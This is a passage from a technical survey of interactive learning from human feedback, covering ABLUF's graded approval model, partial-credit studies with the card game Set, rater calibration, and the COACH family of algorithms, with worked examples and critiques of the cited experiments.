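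That work deals with single decisions. *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback* (2026) covers sequential tasks, where actions change what happens next and feedback varies from person to person. The feedback could be a thumbs-up, a brain response, or a follow-up question that shows a search engine's user didn't get the answer they wanted.

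## Trainers who approve of near misses

The trainer models in Advise, SABL and I-SABL divide actions into right and wrong. An action that is almost right counts as wrong, just like one that is far off, so the learner has to treat any praise for it as a mistake. This does little harm when the agent is a dog that can only run in four directions. But many actions differ by degree, such as setting the speed of a car or the brightness of a lamp, and a person who would like the lamp at 60% will often approve of 55%.

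*Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback* (He, Chen and An, 2020) replaces the two groups with a distance between each action and the one the trainer prefers. As the distance grows, the trainer becomes less likely to approve and more likely to disapprove. The paper's algorithm, ABLUF (adaptive Bayesian learning with uncertain feedback), learns both the policy and how quickly the probability of approval falls with distance.

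### Approval on a curve

Write d for the distance between the learner's action and the trainer's preferred one. The model first turns this distance into a nearness g, using a Gaussian or bell-shaped curve of width σ:

g = e^(−d² / 2σ²)

Nearness is 1 for the preferred action and approaches 0 for distant ones. The probabilities of explicit feedback are then

P(approval) = m+ × g

P(disapproval) = m− × [1 − (1−δ) × g]

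and silence takes up the rest. The trainer's tolerance is σ: a small value describes someone who praises only the preferred action, and a large value someone who is easily pleased. The values m+ and m− are the highest probabilities of approval and disapproval, which apply to the best action and the most distant ones. The constant δ, set to 0.01, leaves a small chance of disapproval even for the preferred action.

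He and colleagues write m+ and m− as μ+ and μ−, and δ as ε. In their paper, a high μ+ describes a trainer who praises often, but in SABL μ+ and μ− are probabilities of silence, so a high μ+ describes a trainer who seldom praises.

Suppose the dog can run to any of six points along one edge of the field, numbered 1 to 6, and the trainer prefers point 3. With σ = 1 and both m values at 0.9, three of the points compare as follows:

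| The dog runs to | Distance | Nearness | Approval | Disapproval | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point 3 | 0 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Point 4 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| Point 6 | 3 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.10 |

Suppose the learner starts out considering all six points equally likely to be the preferred one, then receives one approval for running to point 3. The table shows its posterior under this model and under a right-or-wrong model with an error rate of 0.1.

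| Preferred point | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong model | 7% | 7% | 64% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Graded model | 5% | 24% | 40% | 24% | 5% | 0.4% |

The graded learner is less certain of the exact point than the right-or-wrong learner, but more certain of the area around it. It puts 89% probability on points 2 to 4, compared with 79% for the right-or-wrong learner. It also learns more from disapproval. If the trainer disapproves of point 3, the right-or-wrong learner gives the other five points equal probability, while the graded learner gives point 6 a probability of 28% and points 2 and 4 only 11% each, so it moves well away from point 3.

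The two models differ most when the trainer approves of points on both sides of another point. Suppose the trainer approves of point 2 and then of point 4. Under the right-or-wrong model, one of the approvals must be a mistake, so points 2 and 4 each get a probability of 41% and point 3 gets only 5%. The graded model gives point 3 a probability of 56%, although the dog has never been there.

The formulas leave out some common behaviour, however. He and colleagues suggest that a trainer may stay silent out of confusion, or because an action was "not bad" without being good. That should make silence most common for middling actions. In their model the probability of silence is

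1 − m− − g × [m+ − (1−δ) × m−]

Because g only falls as distance grows, the probability of silence must either rise or fall steadily with distance, so it cannot peak at an intermediate distance.

The graded model also handles accidental approval poorly. SABL allows for mistaken praise of any wrong action, with odds of nine to one against it when the error rate is 0.1. In the graded model, a trainer who prefers point 1 would approve of point 6 only about three times in a million. If σ stayed at 1, one accidental approval of point 6 would favour it over point 1 by about 268,000 to 1, and the trainer would have to scold the dog at point 6 three times to undo the mistake. ABLUF can reduce this effect by raising σ, but it then treats the trainer as more tolerant of everything.

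### How ABLUF learns the policy and the tolerance

ABLUF looks for the policy that makes the training history most probable, without knowing m+, m− or σ. Averaging over all three, as I-SABL does with its two unknown habits, would require a triple integral that has no exact solution and that becomes expensive to approximate numerically. The width σ also has no upper limit, so there is no fixed range to average over. He and colleagues therefore handle σ separately. After each action, the program does the following:

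1. It adds the situation, the action and the trainer's response to the history.
2. It holds σ fixed and updates the policy by expectation maximisation, as I-SABL does, with m+ and m− as the unknown habits.
3. It holds the policy fixed and adjusts σ slightly by gradient descent, which moves a parameter in whichever direction reduces an error.

The error in step 3 is the squared difference between a predicted ratio and an observed one. For approval, the ratio is the probability of praise for some action divided by the probability of praise for the preferred action. Both probabilities contain m+, which cancels, so the program can adjust σ without knowing m+. Suppose the trainer has approved of 90% of runs to the preferred point and 50% of runs to the next one. The observed ratio is 0.56, while σ = 1 predicts 0.61. The program therefore lowers σ, and a value of about 0.92 would match the observed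 ratio. For disapproval, the program makes the same kind of comparison, but with the action furthest from the preferred one.

The observed ratios depend on the program's current estimate of the preferred action. If that estimate is wrong, the program measures every distance from the wrong action and can move σ in the wrong direction. A simpler option would have been to consider a short list of σ values, as Loftin and colleagues did with feedback strategies in their grid world, and update the probability of each value along with the policy.

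It is also not entirely clear which trainers the program considers, because the paper gives both 1 − δ and 1 − m− as upper limits for m+. The second limit fits the stated prior density, but it would exclude a trainer who praises 90% of the best actions and scolds 90% of the worst.

### What the designer has to know

ABLUF requires a numerical distance between any two actions. Light levels and points along a line have one. The actions in the original rat task are four directions, and it is unclear whether "up" or "down" is closer to "left". The answer may depend on where along the left edge the rat appears.

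The model also requires each situation to have one best action, with approval falling equally on either side of it. Someone reading may find a lamp that is slightly too dim much worse than one that is slightly too bright, and the model cannot represent this. The requirement is more dangerous to violate when there are two separate good actions. If a robot can pass an obstacle on the left or the right and the trainer approves of both, the reasoning that led the graded learner from points 2 and 4 to point 3 would steer the robot into the obstacle. Further feedback would correct it, but only after a collision, and the model would still be unable to represent two good routes with a bad one between them.

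### Forty people and a dog with six choices

He et al. tested ABLUF on a new version of the rat-catching task. Each of the four edges is one situation. The rat appears at one of six points on the edge, following a bell-shaped distribution around a hidden best point. The dog chooses a point before it knows where the rat will be, and is less likely to catch the rat the farther away it is. The trainer sees both positions and responds.

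Trainers cannot easily tell which point is best, because luck affects every run. Under the study's formulas, if point 3 is best, a dog that always runs there catches 71% of rats, compared with 55% at point 4 and 7% at point 6. A person who praises a dog for catching a rat at point 4 has judged the outcome correctly, even though point 3 is better.

Forty people each trained three learners in random order, with up to 15 runs per edge. The learners were ABLUF, I-SABL with an error rate of 0.1, and an upper-confidence-bound method (UCB). UCB scores approval as +1, disapproval as −1 and silence as 0, then picks the action with the highest average score plus a bonus for rarely tried actions. ABLUF needed fewer runs, caught more rats per run and ended closer to the best policy, and all these differences were statistically significant.

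The task suits ABLUF's formula for approval. If people praised every catch, their approval would follow the Gaussian curve almost perfectly, with σ of about 1.4. The formula for disapproval fits less well. A person who scolded every miss would scold 29% of runs to the best point, while ABLUF's formula gives a probability of 1% or less. So the study is good evidence that grading helps when outcomes are noisy, but it doesn't show how well ABLUF would work if approval followed some other pattern.

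### Learning how bright people like a room

The second study had no built-in curve. Forty students sat in a room with a computer-controlled lamp, and the system had to learn how bright each of them wanted it for reading, watching videos and talking. There were ten levels, from off to 99% of full brightness. After each change, the student pressed a button for good, bad or no feedback, so giving no feedback was also a deliberate choice. In a fourth condition, called QUERY, students set the level themselves.

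Students stopped when they thought the system had learned what they liked. They then spent a minute in that light and tried two more steps to confirm that neither they nor the system wanted to change it. These are the averages for each situation, with standard deviations:

| Method | Steps | Total distance from the final level |
|---|---|---|
| UCB | 14.72 ± 3.49 | 40.48 ± 11.09 |
| I-SABL | 8.21 ± 3.37 | 23.22 ± 11.82 |
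| Students set the light | 7.85 ± 2.32 | 17.75 ± 4.68 |
| ABLUF | 5.96 ± 1.50 | 13.33 ± 4.59 |

ABLUF took 27% fewer steps than I-SABL, a statistically significant difference. A learner that tried the ten levels in random order, without repeating any, would reach the preferred one after 5.5 tries on average. I-SABL should do about as well with a trainer who always answers and approves of only one level. Its extra steps therefore probably come from treating praise for near misses as praise for the exact level.

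Surprisingly, students took longer when they could set the light themselves. He and colleagues explain that students had to compare similar levels to find their favourite and tended to overshoot, going from too bright to very dark. With ten buttons to try, some students may also have kept comparing levels out of curiosity after finding a comfortable one. The study also treats whatever level a student settled on as the right one, so a method that quickly reached an acceptable level would score better than one that took longer to find the best.

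The results for UCB are harder to interpret. The formula printed in the paper has two counts swapped, which would give the bonus to actions tried often instead of those tried rarely. The paper also defines distance as a sum of squared differences. Standard UCB would try all ten levels before repeating any, which would bring that sum to at least 85, about twice the reported 40.48. Either the baseline was not standard UCB or the published distances do not use squared differences. Neither possibility affects the comparison of steps between ABLUF and I-SABL.

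### Trainers who break the curve

In simulations, He and colleagues compared ABLUF with versions that kept σ fixed at 0.1, 1 or 3, using simulated trainers whose true σ was 1. ABLUF, which has to learn σ, did worse than the version with the correct value but better than the versions with wrong values. It estimated σ accurately in most settings. Its estimates were poor with four situations and nine actions, where 15 steps per situation were too few to find the best actions, and in the smallest task, where an accurate σ made little difference.

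He and colleagues also generated trainers whose response probabilities were random and followed no curve. ABLUF again beat I-SABL and UCB. They call this the worst case, but they still gave the best action in each situation the highest chance of approval and the lowest chance of disapproval. The trainers' habits also stayed constant. The test shows that ABLUF can cope with approval that falls unevenly, but it didn't cover trainers who like two actions equally or consistently praise a near miss more than the best action.

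### Two ways to be nearly right

ABLUF can learn how tolerant a trainer is, but the designer decides in advance what counts as near. *When Teaching A Robot, People Employ Different Feedback Strategies* (Georgiou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a task in which people can reasonably disagree about what counts as near.

The task was the card game Set. Each card has four features (number, shape, colour and fill), each with three possible values. Three cards form a set if, for every feature, they are all the same or all different. Each board in the study had twelve cards and exactly one set, so only one of the 220 possible three-card selections was correct.

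A wrong selection can be close because it contains one or two of the three cards in the solution, or because it satisfies the rule for up to three of the four features. Being close in one way doesn't imply being close in the other, since two cards from the solution plus a badly chosen third may satisfy the rule for none of the features, and three cards from elsewhere on the board may satisfy it for three.

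Thirty-six people watched a robot play eight boards and scored each of its 34 selections from 1 to 10. They had tried each board themselves and seen the solution. The robot followed a script regardless of the scores. Correct selections averaged 9.87 and wrong ones 4.20, and nobody gave every wrong selection the same score.

Georgiou and colleagues then fitted an equation to each person's scores, with one weight for the number of solution cards and another for the number of satisfied features. Nine people gave statistically significant weight only to the cards, seven only to the features, and 20 to both. These groups are a little rough, because a weight that isn't significant may still be above zero, but they matched what people said in interviews afterwards. The equations explained 84% of the variation in a person's scores on average, partly because correct selections nearly always got a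 10. The robot also improved in some way on most boards, so people may have been partly rewarding improvement, which the equations can't separate from rewarding closeness to the solution.

To find out whether these differences matter for learning, Georgiou and colleagues trained a separate neural network on each person's equation. They generated ten million boards of eight cards, selected cards at random from each board, and scored the selection with the equation. The network's only input was the cards, and it learned to predict the score. In the test, the program chose the selection with the highest predicted score.

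After training, the networks found the set on 62.9% of new boards on average, but individual results ranged from 3.2% to 100%. Random guessing among the 56 possible selections would succeed 1.8% of the time, so the worst network had learned almost nothing. The standard deviation was 41 percentage points, so many networks did either very well or very badly. People who knew more about machine learning, AI or the game did not have significantly better equations, although with only 36 people the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

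Each of these equations gives its highest score to the correct selection as long as neither weight is negative, so the failures don't come from people rewarding the wrong thing. A likely reason is that some kinds of partial credit are harder to predict. A network can count satisfied features from the three selected cards, but to count solution cards it has to solve the board first, with no easier signal to learn from along the way.

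No person scored the ten million boards, and the networks treated scores as numbers to reproduce, as TAMER does. A learner with an explicit model of each person's partial credit might have done better. Even so, the gap is large enough that assuming one measure of distance for everyone is risky. If ABLUF played Set with distance defined by solution cards, it would misinterpret feedback from a trainer who gives credit for features, and no value of σ would fix this. A two-weight equation described most people well after 34 scores, so a learner could probably estimate the weights during training, much as I-SABL estimates habits of silence.

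### Can a common scale be recovered?

Some differences between people are only differences in how they use numbers. In *From “Thumbs Up” to “10 out of 10”*, Yu, Aronson and colleagues (2023) had 90 online workers judge the same 100 short clips of a robot trying to press a button. Half used two buttons, good and bad, and half used a scale from 0 to 10. On average, each person's use of the scale differed significantly from that of 84% of the others, compared with 58% for the two buttons.

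The workers then saw the same clips again without being told. On the scale, they gave the same score only 25% of the time, but 78% of their scores were within two points of the first. Random scores would be that close about 40% of the time, so the ratings contain information. With two buttons, people repeated their answer 76% of the time, while random answers would agree half the time. Most people's averages also shifted between the two viewings, usually upwards. Yu and colleagues developed a filter that uses the pattern of a person's scores to work out which ones are positive and how strongly. In a robot reaching task, learners trained on filtered scores did better than those trained on good-or-bad feedback.

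Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, makes a similar correction to ratings of language-model answers. Some raters use only part of a 100-point scale, and some start from a higher baseline. The method fits a straight line for each rater that converts a shared model's scores into that rater's scores, and pulls the line towards the average when the rater has given few ratings. Across 1,394 raters, this cut the prediction error by 8.6% compared with using one line for everyone. Raj also proves that the correction never changes the order of the answers, provided the line slopes upwards. It can therefore account for one rater being harsher than another, but not for two Set players disagreeing about which of two wrong selections is better.

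Another approach uses only the order of a person's ratings. In *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026) take one example from each of a person's rating classes and train a model to put them in the right order. The gap between "bad" and "neutral" doesn't have to equal the gap between "neutral" and "good". Eight people rated simulated robots, choosing their own number of classes, and used between 4 and 12. Learners trained this way learned faster and scored higher than those trained by an earlier method that fixes the boundaries between classes in advance. The researchers trained separate models for each participant, so they never had to merge two people's orderings.

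## Feedback that changes as the learner improves

ABLUF can represent a lenient trainer or a strict one, but not a trainer who starts out lenient and becomes strict. Advise, SABL and I-SABL have the same limitation. In all four, the probability of praise from a given trainer depends only on the action and the target policy, not on the learner's progress. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this assumption in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* and developed COACH, an algorithm that does not rely on it.

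### The same step from three dogs

Workers on Mechanical Turk trained a virtual dog to walk to a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They first read that earlier training had left their dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task, and they watched examples of each. A bad dog walked straight through the green squares, an alright dog avoided them but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. After every step, they gave feedback on a slider from −50 to 50, with "do nothing" at zero.

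Each dog made three trips, and its behaviour followed a script whatever the trainer did. The first two trips were bad, alright or good, depending on the group, and the third was always alright. MacGlashan and colleagues compared the feedback for the first step of the third trip:

| First two trips | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, so the dog is improving | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
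| Alright, so the dog is steady | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good, so the dog is getting worse | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The only significant differences were between the first group and each of the others. The paper gives no sample size, but its test statistics suggest roughly 20 people per group.

The situation, action and target policy were the same for all three groups. Any formula that uses only these predicts the same mix of praise and criticism for each group, whatever the error rate, silence probabilities or tolerance. SABL would have to treat the first group's praise either as a mistake or as evidence that they wanted the detour.

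Earlier studies had found that trainers give less feedback as training goes on, but that could be because they get tired. Fatigue doesn't explain why people would praise a step from one dog and criticise the same step from another.

### Better than usual

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that feedback follows the advantage:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

As before, Q(s, a) is the total reward to expect from taking action a and then following the current policy. V(s) is the average of the Q values, weighted by how often the learner takes each action, so the advantage is positive when an action is better than the learner's usual behaviour in that situation. (Regret, which some models of human preferences use, is a related quantity.)

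Suppose a dog reaches a fork where it can cross the flower bed (Q = 0), take a detour (Q = 6) or take the short path (Q = 10). To keep the Q values fixed, assume its behaviour after the fork doesn't change during training.

| Stage | How often it takes the bed, detour and short path | V | Advantage of the bed | Advantage of the detour | Advantage of the short path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 90%, 5%, 5% | 0.8 | −0.8 | +5.2 | +9.2 |
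| Middle | 20%, 60%, 20% | 5.6 | −5.6 | +0.4 | +4.4 |
| Late | 5%, 5%, 90% | 9.3 | −9.3 | −3.3 | +0.7 |

The trainer praises the detour while the dog mostly tramples the flowers, but criticizes it once V rises above 6. MacGlashan and colleagues make this argument for any three actions with different values.

Praise for the short path also fades, from 9.2 to 0.7. Rearranging the definition shows why:

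A(s, a) = [1 − π(s, a)] × [Q(s, a) − average Q of the other actions]

Here π(s, a) is the probability that the learner takes the action, and the average weights the other actions by how often the learner takes them. As the learner comes to take an action almost every time, the first factor shrinks to zero and so does the praise. Once the whole policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, so the trainer gives no praise.

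Behaviour analysts, who study how to change behaviour with reward and punishment, teach trainers to give feedback this way. They recommend gradually reducing praise for established habits, giving stronger feedback for larger changes, and rewarding rough attempts at first and only better ones later. The NIPS reviewer of Advise described this last technique with the example of the rat and the chain. MacGlashan and colleagues call it policy shaping, but it is unrelated to Griffith and colleagues' policy shaping algorithm.

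The advantage only partly explains the experiment's results. It correctly predicts praise for the improving dog and criticism for the one getting worse. But the steady dog did what it always did, so its advantage was about zero, yet it had the lowest average score of the three. The results are much stronger evidence against a fixed standard than for this formula.

One explanation is that people also judge behaviour against the task itself. In *Teaching is a Process*, Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens (2026) showed 34 people videos of two robots at early, middle and late stages of learning and asked how they would help. Some of the 204 answers compared the robot with its own past or expected behaviour ("the robots aim has improved a lot"), while others measured it against the task ("it fails to even touch the box"). Some people said they would deliberately hold back once the robot was on the right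 track. Participants could not intervene, only describe what they would do, but if people use both standards, that would explain why a steady but mediocre dog earned criticism. Expectations may also have contributed, since a trainer who had scolded the dog for two detours might have expected it to stop taking them.

The balance of praise and criticism is another mismatch. If the learner chooses actions according to its policy, the actions' advantages average zero. In the middle row of the table, for example, 0.2 × (−5.6) + 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 4.4 = 0. Yet nearly all of Knox and Stone's TAMER trainers gave more praise than criticism.

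### How COACH uses the feedback

COACH stands for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans". In an actor-critic algorithm, one part of the program (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates whether each one turned out better or worse than expected. In COACH, the trainer takes over the critic's job. Write θ for the numbers that determine the policy, f for the feedback and α for the learning rate. After each action, the program changes θ by

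Δθ = α × f × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

Changing θ in the direction of the gradient ∇π(s, a) makes the action more probable. Praise moves θ in that direction and criticism moves it the opposite way. Dividing by π(s, a) compensates for the learner having fewer chances to learn about actions it seldom takes.

Many policies use the Boltzmann rule, which here makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to the learned preference for that action. The update then adds α × f × [1 − π(a)] to the preference for the action taken and subtracts α × f × π(b) from the preference for every other action b. Suppose the dog at the fork has equal preferences for its three actions, α is 0.3, and the trainer gives the short path +1. The preference for the short path rises by 0.2, and the other two fall by 0.1 each. The probability of the short path rises from 33% to 40%, and the other two probabilities fall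 to 30% each.

The convergence result comes from a policy gradient theorem that Sutton and colleagues published in 1999. If the feedback for each action is on average Q(s, a) − v(s), where v(s) is any amount that doesn't depend on the action, the updates follow the gradient of expected discounted reward. The policy then converges to a local optimum, which is a policy that no small change would improve. The advantage satisfies this condition with v(s) = V(s), and Q satisfies it with v(s) = 0.

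The offset v(s) makes no difference because the probabilities of the actions always sum to 1. In the example, giving +1 to each of the three actions once from the same starting policy changes each preference by a total of 0.2 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0. A trainer whose feedback is too high by the same amount for every action therefore does no harm on average, so the excess praise that Knox and Stone observed doesn't necessarily break the guarantee.

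The rest of the condition is hard to meet. The feedback has to reflect what the learner would do next under its current policy, and MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that a trainer would have to "peer inside" the learner to know this. In practice, people estimate it from the learner's actions. The size of the feedback also matters, and a button that sends only +1 or −1 can't convey it. The theorem shows that COACH works if people give feedback of this kind, but the dog experiment is only partial evidence that they do.

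### A trainer model without a posterior

COACH has an explicit trainer model because it assumes a formula for the feedback a trainer will give on average. It keeps only the current policy, and doesn't use Bayes' rule to work backwards from feedback to probabilities for different target policies or kinds of trainer. A probability of 0.9 in COACH's policy means that the learner takes that action 90% of the time, whereas in SABL's table it means that the action is 90% likely to be the right one.

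COACH therefore takes little compute to run and is easy to apply to large problems. The designer needs no list of candidate tasks, and the policy can be any differentiable function. COACH also doesn't need the trainer's error rate as an input. If a random fraction ε of signals have the wrong sign, the average signal is (1 − 2ε) times the correct one. At ε = 0.1, the average update still points in the right direction but is 80% as large.

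COACH also works well with a trainer who praises good actions at first and then stops. I-SABL can wrongly treat this silence as disapproval if it has classified the trainer as reward-focused. COACH treats silence as zero feedback and leaves the policy unchanged, which is correct if the action was no better or worse than usual.

The same rule discards information when a trainer's silence is informative. If a trainer praises every right run and ignores every wrong one, SABL learns from every run, while COACH learns only from the praised ones. COACH also can't give less weight to a careless trainer, reverse the signals of one who is usually wrong, or ask about the actions it is least sure of. The grid-world learner used its list of candidate tasks to generalise to squares it had never visited, but COACH can generalise only through the features its policy uses.

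If the signals have a fixed size, COACH is more like Advise than the theory suggests. Both raise an action's score after praise and lower it after criticism. The main difference is that Advise always changes the score by the same amount, while COACH changes it less as the action becomes more probable. Bahrpeyma's classification doesn't count a signal that acts on the gradient as a reward, so theorems about when added rewards leave the best policy unchanged don't apply to it.

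### Delays and long sequences

Real-time COACH adds two mechanisms for fast tasks. The first is a fixed delay of d steps, which allows for the trainer's reaction time. The second is an eligibility trace, a running record of recent actions that lets one signal affect many of them. At every step, the program does the following:

1. It takes an action and adds up any feedback that has arrived, so several quick presses count as one strong signal.
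2. It multiplies the trace e by a decay rate λ between 0 and 1, then adds ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a) for the action taken d steps ago.
3. It changes θ by α × f × e.

The decay parameter λ sets how much of the learner's history the feedback affects, from one action when λ = 0 to a long history when λ is close to 1. The program keeps several traces with different decay rates, and the trainer can choose among them, for example by pressing a different button.

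### Three learners and three kinds of feedback

In the conference version of the paper, MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and a simplified TAMER in a simulated grid of 8 × 5 squares. Q-learning is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that maximises long-run reward. The start and the goal are at opposite ends of one edge, with six squares between them that the learner should avoid. They ran every combination of learner and type of feedback 99 times.

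Task feedback was +5 at the goal, −1 on a forbidden square and 0 otherwise. Action feedback added +1 for every move that matched an optimal policy. Improvement feedback was the exact advantage of each move under the learner's current policy.

| Feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Learned well | Could fail to learn | Poor without a trace; reasonable, but slower than Q-learning, with λ = 0.9 |
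| Action | Poor, because it collected praise in loops | Best | Slightly behind TAMER |
| Improvement | Poor for most of training; 14% of runs still failed after 100 episodes | Very poor at first; 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each learner did best with the feedback it was designed for, but COACH also did well with action feedback, which doesn't change as the learner improves. So, at least in this small grid, a designer who doesn't know whether a trainer's standards will change risks less by assuming they will.

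The TAMER results are harder to interpret. The printed update rule adds each signal to the old estimate, whereas Knox and Stone's version adjusts the estimate to reduce the difference between the predicted and actual signals. If the program followed the printed rule, the comparison was with a learner that accumulates feedback, which TAMER does not do.

### Training a robot in two minutes

MacGlashan and colleagues also trained a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose one of five movements every 33 milliseconds. The trainer, one of the paper's authors, used a game controller with buttons for +1, −1 and +4. The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top:

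- approaching the ball when it was far away and backing off when it was near
- hiding from the ball
- following the ball
- going back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- driving to the cylinder

COACH learned each behaviour in under two minutes, including the time spent checking it. TAMER learned the first three but failed at the last two, which the trainer had built up from simpler parts.

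For the back-and-forth task, the trainer taught the robot how to behave around the ball and then how to behave around the cylinder. After the second stage, TAMER had forgotten some of the first and drifted off course. For the last task, the trainer taught the robot to follow the ball, used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, and then pressed +4. This button used a trace with λ = 0.9999, so an action from two minutes earlier still had about 70% of its weight. The +1 and −1 buttons used λ = 0.95, so an action from one second earlier had about a fifth of its weight. TAMER gave credit only to actions between 0.2 and 0.8 seconds old, so it could not reinforce the whole trip. Its failure on this task is therefore evidence for long traces, but little evidence about whether feedback depends on the learner's policy.

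To investigate the forgetting, MacGlashan and colleagues constructed a case in which rewarding TAMER for a behaviour made it abandon that behaviour. They used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw the ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw the cylinder alone. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after a single reward for doing so, it moved forward.

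Suppose TAMER predicts feedback of 4 for staying and 3 for moving. The agent stays and receives a reward of 1. If each correction halves the error, the prediction for staying falls to 2.5, below the prediction for moving. In COACH, the same reward would make staying more probable, because positive feedback always raises the probability of the latest action.

This failure happens only when praise gets weaker but doesn't stop. If every signal has the same strength, TAMER's estimate approaches that strength, and further praise can't lower it. If the trainer stops responding, TAMER makes no update. Trainers who taper their praise by giving it less often are therefore less of a problem for TAMER than trainers who taper it by giving weaker signals.

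The robot study shows that COACH can work on a fast physical system with an expert trainer. It is weak evidence that COACH would work better than TAMER for other trainers, because the only trainer knew both algorithms and deliberately used the tapering and varied feedback that COACH is designed for. The paper presents the results as qualitative and reports no success rates over repeated attempts.

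### Deep COACH

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (Arumugam, Lee and colleagues, 2019) adapted COACH to neural networks that learn from raw images. Deep COACH limits feedback to −1, 0 or +1. It stores each signal with a window of up to ten steps that led to it, and trains repeatedly on random samples of these windows. As in Deep TAMER, part of the network first learns, without a trainer, to compress images.

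Arumugam and colleagues also added a term that favours policies with nearly equal action probabilities. They had found that the original COACH could become "locked" into repeating one action regardless of feedback. They suspected that mapping large images to a few actions caused this, but the update rule alone can produce the same effect. Criticism of an action changes its preference in proportion to 1 − π(a), so the change is 500 times smaller when the action has probability 0.999 than when it has probability 0.5. For the TurtleBot, MacGlashan and colleagues had used a variant that changes the preferences directly.

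Two of the authors trained the system in the video game Minecraft, where it had to walk to a gold block or patrol the edge of a room. Deep COACH learned each task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block reliably, but the original COACH did not. Only Deep COACH learned a regular patrol. The block task was run five times and the patrol task three times. The trainers gave less feedback as training went on, which fits the advantage model, but they also did this with Deep TAMER.

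Reusing old feedback conflicts with the idea behind COACH, because a stored signal is a judgement of a policy that the learner may no longer follow. Deep COACH multiplies each stored action's contribution by the ratio of its current probability to its old one. This is a standard correction for learning from old actions, but it doesn't update the trainer's judgement. Suppose the trainer praised the detour when the dog took it 5% of the time, and the dog now takes it 60% of the time. Deep COACH therefore multiplies the contribution by 12, although the detour's advantage has dropped from 5.2 to 0.4.

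Deep COACH also always takes the most probable action, so that the trainer sees consistent behaviour. This violates another condition of the convergence result, because a trainer's excess praise cancels out only if the learner samples actions from its policy. If the learner keeps repeating one action, all the excess praise strengthens that action, and the other actions receive none to offset it.

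### Comparing only within a few seconds

*Pref-GUIDE* (2025) handles changing standards differently. It hypothesizes that people reward a learner for exploring early in training but later expect it to pursue the goal. The method therefore compares scores only within groups of ten consecutive scores, covering five seconds, so a score from the start of a session is never compared directly with one from the end. Each group yields 45 pairs. In each pair, the stretch of play with the higher score is preferred, but scores that differ by less than 5% of the range count as a tie. A reward model learns to predict these preferences and continues the training after the person has left.

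The advantage suggests why this could work. The policy changes little in five seconds, so subtracting one score from the other cancels V(s) and leaves just the difference in Q, but only if both scores concern the same situation.

With the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, this method did better in all three games than a model that predicted the raw scores. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than that model in one game. Removing the five-second limit hurt performance, which is evidence that scores given far apart in time aren't comparable. But the limit would also help if people's scores drifted because they were tired or bored. The dog experiment separates these explanations better because it varied the dog's record and kept the step the same.

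### What trainers can see of a learner's progress

MacGlashan and colleagues told the people in the dog experiment how good their dog was. Trainers usually have to judge this themselves, and they can get it wrong. Misjudging Q(s, a) affects COACH more seriously than misjudging only V(s), because an error in V(s) is the same for every action in that situation and cancels on average.

Suppose the short path leads past a second flower bed. A trainer who overestimates the dog will praise the short path before the dog can pass the bed without trampling it, but this praise becomes correct once the dog learns how. A trainer who wrongly expects the dog to trample the bed will keep criticising the short path, and may keep the dog on the detour indefinitely. Underestimating the learner can therefore do more lasting damage than overestimating it.

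People can roughly follow a learner's progress. In *Can You See How I Learn?*, Hilpert, Hou and colleagues (2025) asked the 34 people who watched the two robots to estimate how much of the task each robot had learned. The average estimates rose over time and broadly matched the robots' actual progress, including which robot was ahead at each stage. These viewers had an easier job than most trainers, because the videos condensed all of training into a few minutes and viewers could replay them.

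*Grounding Insight* (Hilpert, Baraka and Broekens, 2026) analysed people's comments and found that they often mistook exploration for random behaviour or a failure to learn, and overlooked gradual improvement. One person dismissed a success as "an accidental movement". Such mistakes would lead a trainer to underestimate the learner. They are easy to make with reinforcement learners, whose estimates can improve over many attempts before their choices change.

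In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025) found errors in the other direction. They had 280 people correct an agent's moves in a grid game over five rounds. After each round, the program switched to whichever of several ready-made policies best matched the corrections. Most participants then watched the old and new policies side by side and chose one. When the new policy was worse across 18 test boards, participants who had watched both policies on the board they had just corrected chose correctly 42.0% of the time, less often than by guessing. Those who had watched a board chosen to show the largest difference in score chose correctly 72.7% of the time.

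Solomon and colleagues attribute the errors to people's tendency to assume that feedback helps, even though everyone had been warned that updates could make the agent worse. Part of the gap may have a simpler cause, since a policy can improve on the board someone has just corrected and get worse on others.

People can also think an agent is learning when it isn't. *Bridging Teacher Expectations and Robot Learning via Coupling Dynamics* (Dallas, Dallas and Louie, 2026) reviews 20 studies of people teaching robots. In some of them, the robot's behaviour was scripted, but its gaze and movements led people to think it was learning, and they adapted their teaching in response.

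One possible remedy is for the learner to display its progress. *Grounding Insight* proposes a signal based on the average size of the changes in the learner's value estimates over the last few steps. In simulation, the signal rose when the learner found a reward and faded as its behaviour settled. The study did not test the signal with trainers. The signal also ignores whether outcomes were better or worse than expected, so it would show a trainer that the learner's estimates were changing, but not whether its policy had improved.

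## Feedback chosen in order to teach

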